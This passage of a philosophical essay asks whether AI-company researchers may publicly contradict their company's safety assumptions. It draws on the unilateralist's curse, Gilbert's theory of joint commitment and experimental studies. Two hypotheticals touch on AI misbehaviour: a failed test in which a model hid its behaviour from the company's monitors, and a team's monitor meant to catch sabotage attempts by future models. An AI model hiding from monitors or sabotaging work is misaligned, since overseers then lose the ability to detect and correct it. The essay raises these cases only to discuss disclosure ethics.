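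These numbers depend on some weak assumptions, the weakest probably being that researchers decide independently. Researchers on one team share a manager, hear the same rumours about what happened to the last person who spoke, and watch one another. In the extreme case the disbelievers act as one, with a 5 percent chance that they all speak and a 95 percent chance that none does. Silence is then equally likely whether there are 60 of them or 10, so outsiders learn nothing from it about how many there are. Real teams are somewhere in between, so 7 percent is too low. The person who speaks under a strict rule may also be unusual. If everyone knows that one researcher would denounce the company whatever the evidence, 85 percent is far too high.

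The calculation also depends on outsiders knowing how freely staff can speak. If they think the silence rule is as likely to exist as not, a silent year leaves the chance that 60 disbelieve at about 38 percent and raises the chance that there is a rule from 50 to about 75 percent. An outsider who assumed there was no rule would have put the chance that 60 disbelieve at 7 percent and felt much safer than the evidence justified. A company that restricts its staff should at least say so, since otherwise people will mistake silence caused by its contracts for agreement.

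The starting odds and the choice of just two possibilities are also invented, but the general result doesn't depend on them. People can learn from silence only if those who disagree would have had a fair chance of speaking. This gives a group of disbelievers a reason to make sure somebody speaks, and gives Ruth a stronger one if she suspects all the others are waiting.

### The unilateralist's curse

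If all disbelieving staff felt a duty to speak, a company would have many people who might say something harmful, and one would be enough to cause the harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think it too dangerous to publish. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

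Everyone in the group, including the scientist, was trying to do what was best. The scientist wasn't unusually careless, but the members' estimates varied. When any member can act alone, the one with the most favourable estimate decides for all of them, and that estimate is likely to be too high. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the bidder who values the item most wins and has quite possibly overpaid.

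If a disclosure would be harmful, and each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When each person has a 1 percent chance of this mistake, the chance of disclosure is under 10 percent with ten people, about 63 percent with 100, and about 87 percent with 200. Like the silence calculation, this one assumes that people make mistakes independently, so it overstates the risk for colleagues who tend to make the same mistakes.

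Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They might first share their evidence and reasoning, or act only if the benefits look clearly greater than the harms. They might also follow the group's decision while still disagreeing with it. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Ruth could imagine a vote among everyone who has seen the failed test, and keep the test confidential unless she thinks most of them would vote to publish it.

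This is a strong argument for caution about the test itself. Suppose the report describes in detail how a model hid its behaviour from the company's monitors. Ruth may think the public needs to see it, but if she is wrong, the company can't retrieve those details from the people who have copied them. She should assume that others with access have considered publishing and decided against it, and ask what they might have noticed that she missed.

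### Whether an opinion can carry the curse

An opinion differs from such a report because others can answer it. If Ruth says "one chance in five", the company can reply with its reasons the same afternoon, and a colleague can say her own estimate is four in five. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is milder when people can undo an action. It still exists, because undoing an action takes effort and some of the harm may happen before anyone does so.

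The more important difference is that one leak is enough to reveal a secret, whereas the audience can consider many opinions together. Bostrom and colleagues contrast the curse with Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a group's combined judgement tends to improve as the group grows, provided that each member is more likely right than wrong and that they don't all make the same mistakes. Every extra person who might leak makes a harmful leak more likely, but as more of Ruth's colleagues give their estimates, the public gets closer to the group's average.

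This works only if the people who speak are reasonably typical. If the most alarmed researchers give interviews and everyone else stays quiet, the public hears something closer to the highest estimate of danger, and the curse partly returns. Having moderate and optimistic staff speak as well is a better remedy than silencing the alarmed ones.

Some opinions are also hard to answer. The company's best reply to Ruth may be another confidential result, which it can't publish without helping attackers. Investors might sell their shares before they hear any reply, or a customer might move to a rival with weaker safeguards. Ruth should take these possibilities seriously, and if she knows her company has contrary evidence it can't reveal, she ought to say so whenever she can without breaking a confidence. But if a company could defeat any critic by mentioning secret evidence, it would never have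 to defend its claims.

Bostrom and colleagues also concede that if other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, following the principle of conformity makes that imbalance worse, a concession relevant to AI companies. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of the officials who could have leaked them would presumably have voted against it, so the principle seems to imply that he should have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that including outsiders in the imagined vote might avoid this result. They admit that it isn't clear from history that the principle would have done more good than harm, though they add that people may remember successful mavericks better than disastrous ones. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, treats this admission as a reason to doubt the principle.

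An AI researcher deciding whether to speak publicly already has to consider her salary, her unsold shares, her manager's opinion and perhaps a contract. These all discourage her from speaking, so the field is unlikely to have too many honest forecasts. The balance may be different for dangerous technical details, because a single mistaken disclosure can do so much damage.

The curse also applies to the companies. In another of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, twenty nations could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one sprays because it thinks the benefits outweigh the harms, and the temperature drops for everybody. Several AI companies likewise decide separately whether their safety methods are good enough for them to release a much stronger model, and the most optimistic will tend to go first. If Ruth's managers ask her to defer to her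 colleagues' judgement before she gives an opinion on a panel, she can fairly ask whether they intend to defer to other companies' judgement before they release such a model.

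## Whether employees are parties to the company's stated assumptions

Of the four positions, only Gilbert's depends on whether Ruth has made a joint commitment, because such a commitment binds only its parties. Loyalty is supposed to come with the job, the right to warn belongs to every employee, and the duty to speak depends on things like what a person knows and whether people will listen. Ruth is a party to her team's view because she nodded along with seven colleagues, but that doesn't make her a party to the company's announcement.

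Suppose the company has 3,000 employees. Six people drafted the announcement of its safety assumptions, the chief executive approved it, and everyone else read it on the website once it was published. These readers don't meet Gilbert's conditions for the basic kind of joint commitment, since they couldn't have openly shown readiness to believe a statement they hadn't seen. If they are parties to the assumptions, something other than agreement must have made them so.

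### Authorising leaders to settle the company's view

The best argument that all staff are parties to the company's stated assumptions is that they have let their leaders decide such things for them. In *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility*, Gilbert (2011) gives an example in which Jim tells Jack, "You decide where we go from here," and Jack agrees. When Jack later announces that they'll stop in five minutes, he commits them both to stopping without needing to ask Jim again. Gilbert thinks this can happen on a large scale, and that people in a large population can slowly become jointly committed even if they never all meet and each knows only a few of the others.

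An employee who accepts a job usually knows that executives decide the company's official position on safety. By taking the job, she arguably shows that she is willing to let them, as all her colleagues have. So when the executives publish an assumption, they commit her and everyone else to it.

The argument can also cover people who join later. Gilbert allows a newcomer to "sign on" to an existing joint commitment, with the same standing as the rest, if both they and the existing parties express their readiness for it. An offer letter and a signed acceptance look a little like such an exchange. De Ridder (2022), in *Group belief reconceived*, says that members should endorse the procedure by which their group forms its beliefs, but that joining can be enough if people understand membership to involve such endorsement.

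The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela made a related distinction between "operative" members, who decide what a group believes, and non-operative members, who don't. On his account, the operative members jointly accept a view, and the others tacitly accept it or at least ought to. Schwengerer (2024), in *Self-Knowledge in Joint Acceptance Accounts*, gives the example of Apple, where the chief executive helps determine what the company intends but a shop clerk does not. The operative members can also vary by subject, so a finance officer might settle the company's position on tax and have no say in anything else. At Ruth's company, a mid-level alignment researcher could be an operative member on whether the methods will scale, while the far more senior head of sales is not.

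Tuomela's distinction has the advantage of explaining how a company of 3,000 can hold a view without every employee agreeing to it. But the argument also implies that employees can be implicated in the company's wrongs. Gilbert describes a group whose members have jointly accepted that a man called Rex will set their goals. Rex has the group do something horrible. Some members didn't know about the goal, and some had voted against Rex and taken every legal step to keep him out. Gilbert thinks these members may be personally blameless, yet they can still truly say "we did this", and it can make sense for them to feel what she calls "membership guilt". If every engineer is a party to a safety claim that turns out to be reckless, every engineer is in this position. A company that asks its staff for restraint because they are parties to the claim can't consistently exclude them if it goes wrong.

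### Why taking a job is not enough

In Gilbert's example, Jack gets his authority from Jim, but executives don't get theirs from engineers. The owners choose a board, the board appoints a chief executive, and the chief executive could publish the announcement even if every engineer had written "I do not authorise this" on their contract. So executives' power to settle the company's official view doesn't show that employees gave it to them. Employees may just recognise a power that somebody else conferred, much as a tenant recognises that the landlord's agent can speak for the landlord.

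What someone expresses by taking a job also matters. A person who joins a political party normally takes up its cause with the other members. An accountant whom the party hires to do its books does not, and nobody would feel let down to hear him criticise the manifesto over dinner, though they might think him tactless. When he says "I accept your offer", he openly expresses readiness only to do the books. His motive for taking the job doesn't settle the matter, because on Gilbert's view people can commit themselves for money or out of fear.

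Safety researchers are probably somewhere between the party member and the accountant. Many join for the mission, and an interviewer may well ask what they think of it. But someone can share the aim of making AI safe and still disagree about which methods will achieve it. They may even join because they think the current methods are poor.

Even if staff authorise their leaders to settle the company's view, that authority has limits. An engineer who accepts that executives will weigh the evidence and reach a conclusion hasn't agreed that they may pick whatever investors would like to hear. De Ridder proposes that a group believes a claim only if its operative members each think the procedure they used is likely to lead to the truth. If the executives just picked what investors would like to hear, then on this account the company doesn't believe its own announcement, and there is no group belief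 for the engineer to be a party to.

Tuomela's phrase "or at least ought to" doesn't show that ordinary employees are committed to accepting the company's assumptions. He holds that when the operative members accept a view, they commit the others to accepting it too, but whether this applies to ordinary employees is the point in dispute. Tacit acceptance may not require much of them either. An engineer who builds tools on the premise that the methods will scale already accepts that claim, and she could do so for years without owing anyone silence about her doubts.

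### Whether thousands of people can know that they have all agreed

Joint commitment also requires common knowledge. The eight people in Ruth's meeting could see one another nod, but an employee in the Dublin office has no comparable way of knowing that her 2,999 colleagues are ready to endorse a claim about alignment, that they know she is ready too, and so on.

The philosopher Alban Bouvier looked at three cases from science: the discovery that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, the Copenhagen school of quantum mechanics and the Austrian school of economics. He concluded that Gilbert needed to distinguish between kinds of joint commitment. He thinks common knowledge is a hard condition to meet, even in Gilbert's weak sense, and he seriously doubts that an "implicit" joint commitment is possible at all. Hardly anyone at a company explicitly authorises executives to decide what "we" believe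 about alignment, so defenders of the argument from authorisation have to say that staff do it implicitly. If Bouvier is right, their argument is seriously weakened.

Even if everyone at the company knows that everyone else works from the assumption, that doesn't make it common knowledge that they are ready to be bound by it. Seumas Miller, reviewing Gilbert's 2014 book, imagines two strangers, John and Mary, locked in adjoining hotel rooms and unable to communicate. A machine in the wall between them will give each a chocolate bar if both insert a key within five minutes, and it is common knowledge between them that both want one. Surely they will both insert their keys. If a fly distracts John and he misses his chance, Mary will be irritated, but Miller denies that John owed her anything.

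The staff of a large company may be more like John and Mary than like Ruth's team. They coordinate around an assumption because each knows that the others are using it, and they are annoyed when someone makes this harder. So a stranger's complaint about a dissenter in another department is weak evidence that the two were parties to any commitment. Miller goes further and doubts that expressing readiness creates a commitment even between two people, since telling someone you are ready to commit seems only to inform them that you are. If so, Ruth may not be committed to her team either. Gilbert replies that once everyone has openly expressed readiness, nothing more is needed, just as a person needs to do nothing more after making a decision. This is plausible for eight people in a room, who would be baffled if one of them later said she had only been reporting her state of mind.

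### What "we believe" means on a company website

Company safety documents often use the word "we", and a sentence like "we believe our methods will scale" could easily be read as including every employee. Gilbert thinks that "we", used of people collectively, standardly refers to people who are jointly committed, or are about to be, whom she calls a plural subject. Part of her evidence is that the word can seem presumptuous. For example, a woman might turn down a man who asks "Shall we go for a walk?" but accept if he asks whether she would like to go for a walk with him.

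Jansen (2018), in *We are no Plural Subject*, disagrees. He claims that "we" refers to some plurality of people that includes the speaker, and that these people may or may not be jointly committed, though he doesn't deny that plural subjects exist. "We play patience" can be true of people who each play alone. Likewise, a new employee can say "we released our first model in 2021" even if she was still at school that year. On Jansen's view, the "we" in a safety document might refer to the executives, the authors or the whole staff, and a reader can't tell from the word alone which of them have committed themselves to anything.

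Gilbert's account gives almost the same result. She recognises a "tendentious" use of "we", where the speaker talks as if a plural subject existed while knowing that it doesn't, and an "initiatory" use, where the speaker invites others to form one. A company that writes "we believe" could be doing either. But others have to accept the invitation, and an engineer who only reads the page hasn't accepted it.

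### What the company owes and what its staff owe one another

The company may well be committed to its announcement even if most of its staff are not parties to it. Heim (2015), in *Commitments in Groups and Commitments of Groups*, distinguishes what a group owes from what its members owe one another. In Heim's example, some friends order a large pizza. As a group they owe the restaurant the full price, and each friend owes the others a fair share. If one of them pays too little, the others can rebuke her, but the waiter can't as long as he gets his money. The shares add up to the bill, so both commitments require the same payments. Heim still counts them as separate because the group owes the restaurant, while the friends owe one another.

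A company that asks the public to trust its safety plan arguably owes the public something in return, such as correcting the plan when it turns out to be wrong. A journalist can press the company about that, but she can't demand that a particular engineer defend the plan. The engineer made no promise to the public, so he doesn't break one by contradicting the plan.

Heim does think, however, that each member of a group has at least a minimal commitment to help the group keep its commitments. So it again matters who belongs to the group, since the people at the next table owe nothing towards the pizza. It also matters what the group has committed itself to. If Ruth's company owes the public a sound safety plan, then an employee who points out a flaw in it may be helping the company keep its commitment.

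Ruth's team and her company both hold that the methods will scale, but she can be a party to the team's commitment without being a party to the company's. If she flatly contradicts the claim on the panel, her seven teammates can rebuke her as fellow parties. The head of marketing, whom she has never met, can legitimately complain that she has hurt the company or confused the audience, but can't rebuke her as a fellow party.

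Speaking out doesn't necessarily end her membership either. Heim thinks that whistleblowing puts a person outside the group, and cites Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents about American surveillance. US officials called him a traitor, while he said he was acting for "the world I love". But Heim has in mind someone who exposes a corrupt organisation. Gilbert says in a note that personal protests may not go against a group's underlying commitments, and that even if they do, the protester doesn't necessarily stop being a member. That fits Ruth better, because she wants to give a forecast on Thursday and still attend the team meeting on Friday.

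### A team, a paper and a new engineer

Five engineers who build monitoring tools at Ruth's company hold a planning meeting in March. They agree that their monitor will catch at least nine in ten sabotage attempts by next year's models, and they plan their work around this. All five are parties to this assumption, including the one who privately thinks the figure will be six in ten. They would probably also pass Townsend's stricter test, which requires the parties to have settled for themselves whether the claim is true, since they met largely to do that. If one engineer had said "I can't go along with that", she would not be a party, though the other four might still have committed themselves.

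Suppose the company then copies the team's sentence into its published safety plan. The five are still the only parties to their agreement among the company's 3,000 employees. A sixth engineer who arrives in June and says "Fine, I'll work with that" is a borderline case, because she has agreed to use the figure as a premise but probably to nothing more.

It is harder to judge whether everyone named on a company safety paper is a party to its assumptions. Suppose a paper lists twenty authors, of whom four wrote the chapter on assumptions and sixteen ran experiments or wrote other chapters. The four are parties. The sixteen probably are too, because each could see the list of assumptions, let their name appear under the whole text, and could have withdrawn. An author who wants to be responsible only for the experiments can have the paper say so, which serves as a personal disclaimer made in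 advance.

Ruth seems to stop being a party to her team's view when she resigns, because she was bound as a member of the team. The twenty, though, are bound as authors, and an author who resigns is still an author, so moving to a university wouldn't obviously release her from what she and her co-authors agreed to say. In practice the commitment probably fades as the paper ages. Few people would feel betrayed if a co-author changed her mind two years later because of new results. The executive who approved the paper for the company is in a similar position to the authors, so a senior person who contradicts the company's message may be breaking a commitment that a junior one never made.

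Omar joined the company eight months after the announcement, to make training runs cheaper. He signed an employment contract and a confidentiality agreement. When his interviewer mentioned the safety plan, he said it was interesting. Omar is not a party to the claim that the methods will scale, because calling the plan interesting isn't agreeing with it, and nothing he signed mentions alignment. At most he has agreed to let the executives speak for the company, so he shouldn't tell an audience that his company expects the methods to fail. But he breaks no joint commitment if he says flatly that they will fail. He would still be wise to add a disclaimer, because his listeners can't tell whether he helped write the announcement.

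Omar could easily become a party to a collective belief. Andersen (2017) quotes and partly endorses a passage in which Gilbert expects scientists to form such beliefs as they talk about their work "in small and large groups". If someone at lunch says that the methods will obviously scale, and Omar and four others murmur agreement, Gilbert's theory seems to imply that the six are now jointly committed to that belief. But Omar would owe restraint only to the other five, and only in circumstances where the commitment was relevant.

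He might also come to owe his colleagues something without any joint commitment. Gilbert gives the example of regularly giving food to a homeless person near her house. She never promised or decided to continue, but the person now relies on her, so she may be morally committed to going on. If Omar spends five years defending the safety plan at conferences, his colleagues may come to rely on him in the same way. It would then be decent to warn them before he changes his public position, but he would not owe them permanent silence.

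### Who was consulted, who signed and who may change the text

Most real employees are harder to classify than Omar, but a few facts about how the company wrote its assumption would help. Schwengerer notes that it makes sense to ask a group how it knows that it believes something, and that the group can answer by pointing to a discussion, a vote or the expertise of certain members. If Ruth's managers tell her that "we" believe the methods will scale, she can ask who discussed it. They will often answer with a list of names, and those people are the most likely to be parties to the assumption.

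Consultation alone doesn't make someone a party. The company might send a draft to its 90 safety staff and give them a week to comment. Twelve reply that they are happy with it, eight reply that it is overconfident, and 70 don't answer. The twelve can reasonably be counted as parties. The eight have refused, although they could still be bound if they had earlier agreed to accept the majority's decision. The other 70 may have been busy, so their silence doesn't show that they agreed.

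A signature is better evidence, but how strong it is depends on what the person signed. A company that wanted all its staff to be parties to its assumptions could ask each of them to sign the sentence "I join my colleagues in the view that our present methods will scale," and show everyone the list. Researchers would find the request awkward, though, and the company would soon learn how many refused. A manager who would hesitate to circulate that sentence shouldn't assume that staff agreed to it by accepting a job.

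Who can change the text may be the best evidence of whether employees are parties to it. The parties to a joint commitment can give it up only together, unless they have arranged otherwise. If the leader of the monitoring team changed "nine in ten" to "seven in ten" without asking the other four members, they could fairly object. But if the chief executive changed "will scale" to "may scale" on the website, nobody would think that Omar had been bypassed.

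Defenders of the authorisation argument can reply that staff have authorised the chief executive to make such changes too. But then the staff should be able to withdraw that authority together, just as Jim and Jack could agree that Jack will no longer choose the route. Employees of most companies cannot do this. Even the OpenAI staff who helped bring Sam Altman back in 2023 did it by threatening to leave.

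## How much a joint commitment binds when public safety is at stake

Omar never joined in the company's view, but Ruth nodded in her team's meeting. If she flatly denies on the panel that the methods will scale, she breaks an obligation to her seven teammates. That doesn't settle whether she should do it, because it can be right to break an obligation.

### Promises to robbers and murderers

On Gilbert's view, neither "coercive circumstances nor immoral content" stops a joint commitment from obliging the people who made it. Lefkowitz discusses two of her examples in a review of her book *A Theory of Political Obligation*. In the first, Jack surprises Carol while she is robbing his house, and she makes him promise at gunpoint not to call the police. Gilbert agrees that morality doesn't require Jack to keep the promise, and that Carol wouldn't be morally justified in rebuking him for breaking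 it. But Gilbert thinks he still has an obligation of some kind, because Carol is in a position to say, "But you promised." In the second, Belle pays Alice for a promise to kill Cass. Alice ought not to do it, all things considered. Gilbert still thinks Alice owes it to Belle to kill Cass, and that this explains why Belle can demand compensation if Alice doesn't.

Gilbert calls such obligations "genuine", meaning that they override a person's inclinations and self-interest, though another obligation can outweigh them. Suppose a magazine offers Ruth $5,000 for an article that flatly contradicts her team. Wanting the money wouldn't justify writing it, but she might be justified if the article could save lives.

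This makes the duty easy to acquire, since a nod given out of tiredness or fear is enough. It also means that knowing she has the duty gives Ruth little guidance about what to do. A colleague who says "You owe it to us not to contradict this" may be right, but Ruth may still be justified in contradicting it. If Alice can have the same kind of obligation to commit a murder, the mere fact that Ruth has one can't count for much when lives are at stake.

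Lefkowitz thinks even this concedes too much. He compares joint commitments to laws, which can exist without giving anyone a good reason to obey them. He imagines that another robber, Fran, also stole from Jack but made him promise nothing. It would be bizarre for Fran to rebuke Jack for calling the police, but less so for Carol. Lefkowitz accepts that Jack's promise makes Carol's complaint intelligible, but he denies that it gives Jack any reason to keep quiet. Gilbert's account seems to imply that Jack would be irrational to call the police simply because he wants his belongings back, and Lefkowitz thinks he wouldn't be. Lefkowitz also finds it odd to call something a genuine reason if moral reasons always override it, as they seem to when a promise is coerced or immoral.

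Lefkowitz seems right about Carol, whose "But you promised" sounds more like cheek than a claim Jack has to weigh. His objection would matter to Ruth if her manager had threatened to dismiss anyone who didn't nod, or if the team had settled on its line in order to deceive the public. In either case, Gilbert would say Ruth has an obligation that something weightier may override, while Lefkowitz would say she may have no obligation at all. But Ruth was only tired, and her team was honestly trying to decide what to tell management, so the comparison with armed robbers doesn't release her from the obligation.

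### Whether the group's purpose matters

In his review of Gilbert's 2014 book, Seumas Miller objects to her account of people who jointly support a totalitarian government. On her account, these people acquire commitments to one another, but moral considerations override those commitments. Miller thinks the supporters should acquire no commitments, because the government is repugnant from the start.

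On Miller's own theory, what group members owe one another depends partly on the moral importance of their goal. He imagines John and Mary again in their adjoining locked hotel rooms, but now the device in the wall is a bomb that will kill them both in five minutes unless each inserts a key. They can't communicate, so they have made no agreement and expressed no readiness for anything. Miller holds that each still has a moral obligation to insert the key because of the lives they would save.

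Ruth's team also exists to prevent a disaster. If its members' obligations come from that purpose, a public remark that made disaster less likely would be part of her job. Her colleagues might reply that her remark would make disaster more likely, perhaps by sending customers to a less careful company. They could be right, but that is an argument about consequences, which she could answer with evidence, and the fact that she nodded would add little to it.

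Miller also suspects that joint commitments are superfluous wherever people have made an ordinary agreement. In one of Gilbert's examples, Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. Ned soon realises that he will manage only half the climb, but he hasn't yet told Olive, who may have secretly given up too. Gilbert thinks that they both still intend to reach the top, since neither has released the other. Miller replies that they have stopped acting together, and that if they still owe each other anything, their agreement is the obvious reason. Agreements create moral obligations, and it is much easier to believe that a threat or a wicked purpose cancels a moral obligation than that a separate, non-moral obligation survives both.

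Gilbert appeals to the parties' own understanding. She writes that her critics may deny that people who plan something bad together have obligations to one another, but that those people "may well think otherwise". Psychologists and philosophers can test this claim because it is about what people think.

### Experiments on robberies, walks and hikes

Two of Gilbert's opponents relied on their own intuitions. Michael Bratman held that a robber who tries to hold his partner to an obligation is only bluffing, and Facundo Alonso found it "intuitively clear" that robbing a bank together creates no obligations between the robbers.

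In *Normativity in joint action*, the philosophers Gomez-Lavin and Rachar gave 101 American adults one of two stories. In one, a cash machine malfunctions and sprays out $20 bills. One person grabs as many as possible, while another catches a few and walks off. In the other, two men are breaking into a cash machine when the one holding the bag suddenly leaves. Participants rated how far the person leaving was obliged to tell the other, from 0 (no obligation) to 6 (total obligation). The median was 0 for the strangers and 5 for the burglars, even though participants rated the burglary completely wrong. Most people apparently believe that partners owe each other something even when what they are doing together is wrong.

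The burglars were acting together but also behaving worse than the strangers, so either difference might explain the result. To separate the two, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2024), in *Collective Action, Morality and Friendship*, gave each of 326 adults one of six stories. Some were about honest people who return the money to the bank, and some were about people who had promised each other to go through with it. Participants also rated whether the person leaving had to seek the other's permission. These were the median ratings, again from 0 to 6.

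| Story | Duty to tell the other | Duty to seek permission |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest strangers | 0 | 0 |
| Dishonest pair acting together | 5 | 2 |
| Dishonest pair who promised | 5 | 3 |
| Honest strangers | 1 | 0 |
| Honest pair acting together | 2 | 0.5 |
| Honest pair who promised | 4 | 2 |

Gomez-Lavin and Rachar conclude that people see obligations in both honest and dishonest joint action. Their evidence for honest joint action is weak here, because the difference between 1 and 2 was not statistically significant. Their earlier work provides better evidence. In it, 153 people read about a man whose car had broken down and rated a passer-by's duty to say he was leaving. The median rating was 0 if the passer-by had just walked past, but 4 if he had helped to push the car for a few seconds.

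Surprisingly, the burglars got higher ratings than the honest pair. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar suggest that being left behind during a burglary does more harm, or that readers assumed the burglars had planned ahead. If the greater harm explains the ratings, people may think Ruth owes her colleagues more when her remark could get them into serious trouble than when it would merely annoy them.

People were less willing to grant a right to rebuke. In another of the 2019 studies, 160 adults read about two people walking on Fifth Avenue, one of whom turns off after six blocks. The median rating of the other's right to call that person out was 0 out of 6 if they had just walked side by side, and 1 if they had been chatting. This fits poorly with Gilbert's claim that owing someone an action and being open to their rebuke are the same thing. She can answer that people may have standing to rebuke without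 being justified in using it, and participants may have been rating the justification. The studies don't show which of the two they were rating.

Permission is a bigger problem for her theory, on which the parties normally need one another's agreement to leave. But in *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action*, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2021) put the Fifth Avenue story to 214 adults and found little support for a duty to seek permission unless the pair had made a promise. The median rating of that duty was 0 for a pair who chatted briefly, 1 for a pair who also laughed and kept pace with each other, and 3 for a pair who had promised to walk together. In a follow-up with 192 people, the duty to tell the other person scored 5 and the duty to seek permission scored 1. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar therefore called for a "new normativism", a theory on which acting together creates obligations,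 but people can leave without wronging anyone if they say they are going.

Löhr (2022), in *Recent Experimental Philosophy on Joint Action*, objected that this conclusion went beyond the evidence. The studies asked whether a person "should" tell the other, but asked whether they "have to" seek permission, and people often think they should do something without thinking they have to. Participants might also have been thinking of politeness, which is compatible with Bratman's view. And an obligation that someone can end just by saying they are leaving hardly seems to be an obligation.

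In *Response to Löhr*, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2023) tested the complaint about wording by asking 101 new participants whether the person "should" seek permission. The median was still close to 0 for the pair who chatted and was 4 for the pair who had promised, and neither result differed significantly from the one with the old wording. This answers the complaint fairly well, but it doesn't rule out politeness, a suggestion they think needs more development before anyone can test it. They also point out that a duty to give timely warning is still a duty, even if the person warned can't veto anything.

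The most damaging results for Gilbert come from her own example of the hike. In *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, Michael and Butterfill (2022) preregistered a study that kept as close as possible to her wording. They divided 92 people into three groups. One group read that Ned and Olive were hiking to the top as planned, and another read that both had secretly given up. The third read that Olive had planned the hike alone and came across Ned on the path. In every version, a friend asks how far they are going, and Olive says, "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill." Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that this was accurate.

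If Gilbert is right, the secret change of mind should make no difference, but the average rating fell from 4.56 when the plan was intact to 2.43 when both had given up. That was even lower than the 2.86 for people who had never planned anything together. Ratings of whether Ned and Olive had a commitment to reach the top fell similarly, from 4.08 to 2.43. A second experiment with 91 people replaced Olive's stilted sentence with "We will walk to the top of the hill", and the drop was nearly the same. Ratings of their obligation to reach the top hardly differed between the groups, perhaps because "obligation" seemed too strong a word for a hike. Michael and Butterfill conclude that even systematically collected intuitions may be a poor basis for a theory of joint action.

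These results cast some doubt on an implication of Gilbert's theory, that Ruth could truthfully tell the chair "We think they will scale" even if all eight members of her team privately disagreed. If people judge shared beliefs as they judge shared hikes, many would call that answer inaccurate. It would seem more accurate to them if several of the eight did expect the methods to scale.

But all these experiments concern shared actions. None covered a colleague who contradicts a view the group had settled on, or tested whether saying "speaking personally" would make a difference. Someone who walks off during a burglary leaves a partner to finish it alone, whereas Ruth will be back on Friday running the same experiments as before. The ratings are evidence that people expect notice from a partner, but weaker evidence that colleagues expect it from a dissenter.

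### When the shared view may be false

Unlike a walk, a safety claim can be false. The philosopher Kay Mathiesen questions whether group views formed as Gilbert describes can be epistemically rational (roughly, held because of the evidence). One of Gilbert's examples, quoted by Townsend, shows why someone might doubt it. Roz believes that no country is ever justified in taking up arms against another. When Mark says forcefully that a defensive war is justifiable, she replies "Yes, indeed" to avoid an argument. Mark may not have meant it either. According to Gilbert, the two now collectively believe that a defensive war is justifiable, although evidence played no part.

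Gilbert answers that critics confuse the members' motives with the group's reasons. Roz's wish to avoid an argument helped cause the shared view, but it isn't the pair's reason for holding it. Similarly, Ruth nodded because she was tired, but if a journalist asks her team why it expects the methods to scale, the team will talk about its results, which might be excellent. Gilbert gives a similar reply to the objection that nobody can believe something at will. Each member chose to nod, but it doesn't follow that the group chose what to believe.

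This is a fair defence of the claim that groups can have good reasons, but public safety also depends on how quickly a group notices that its reasons have stopped being good. Suppose a new result lowers six of the eight members' private estimates from 70 to 30 percent. Under Gilbert's rule, none of them may bluntly contradict the shared view, and each might assume that the others are still confident. The team could keep assuring the people who build the models that the methods will scale until somebody puts the question on an agenda, whereas a researcher working alone could have changed her mind that afternoon. The rule does allow any of the six to say, "Personally, I'm down to 30 percent," so it is dangerous mainly in teams whose members have forgotten this.

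Townsend's revision would also help, because it requires members to be committed to the claim *as true*. By that standard, Roz and Mark probably have no group belief, and neither does a team that nodded just to end a meeting. Even if a team did settle the question, "We settled this" would be a poor reply to a researcher who has a failed test result.

Andersen and Hanne Andersen argue for another limit, which is that a change in circumstances sometimes lets people break a joint commitment without risking rebuke. If the methods failed their test a month after the team's meeting, few people would expect Ruth to go on stating the old view. She would have less excuse for dropping it if she had already seen the result when she nodded and had kept it to herself.

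In her reply to Andersen, Gilbert suggested that scientists' collective beliefs help explain why some of their personal beliefs become so entrenched. Andersen agrees, but doubts that whole scientific communities have a motive to commit themselves to claims that most members already believe. The philosopher Kristina Rolin had suggested as a motive that a researcher can responsibly rely on an assumption from outside her field if the relevant experts are obliged to defend it against challenges.

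Andersen doubts that a whole community would commit itself to assumptions on these terms, but the motive is realistic inside a company. The engineers who decide how much freedom to give a model can't check the alignment research, so they depend on Ruth's team to stand behind it. If this dependence is why the commitment is worth having, Ruth has a strong reason to tell those engineers that she can no longer defend the claim. If she kept repeating it out of loyalty, they would lose the expert defence they rely on.

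### People who were not at the meeting

Gilbert's theory mostly describes what the parties owe one another, and some of the arguments about it leave out everybody else. Tossut (2015), in *On Acting Because of a Joint Commitment*, uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, she loses 3 and the other gets 3. Tossut argues that on Gilbert's account a party to a joint commitment thinks only about the pair's total, which is highest, at 4, when both cooperate. Such a player would never want to leave the commitment, while a player who thinks only of her own score would do best to leave without telling the other. So neither kind of player has a reason to ask for permission to leave or, for similar reasons, to grant it.

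In the book that Miller reviewed, Gilbert had already written that a joint commitment leaves a person able to act on their own best judgement, and that breaking away from a collective action is sometimes "rationally required". Tossut doubts that Gilbert can fit this into her theory. But the game has only two players, and nobody else gains or loses anything. Ruth speaks because she is worried about people who may never have heard of the company, not about her own score or her team's.

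Outsiders are in a different position from the team because they agreed to nothing. Eight mountaineers may decide together to climb a dangerous face, and each can then hold the others to it, but their agreement can't give them permission to send rocks down on a village below. Likewise, Ruth's teammates can release her from her obligation to them or insist on it, but they can't waive outsiders' claims. Danger to outsiders therefore counts against the joint commitment in a way that danger to the team might not. If the only risk were that the team would waste two years on a hopeless project, its members could reasonably answer that they had all agreed to take it.

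If Ruth says on the panel that her team expects the methods to scale but that she personally would give them one chance in five, she breaks no joint commitment. She doesn't need a grave danger to justify that answer, and could give it even if she thought the worst outcome was a disappointing product. At most she owes her colleagues some notice. She could tell them in five minutes on Wednesday that the question is likely to come up and what she plans to say. The experiments suggest that people care much more about this sort of warning than about permission.

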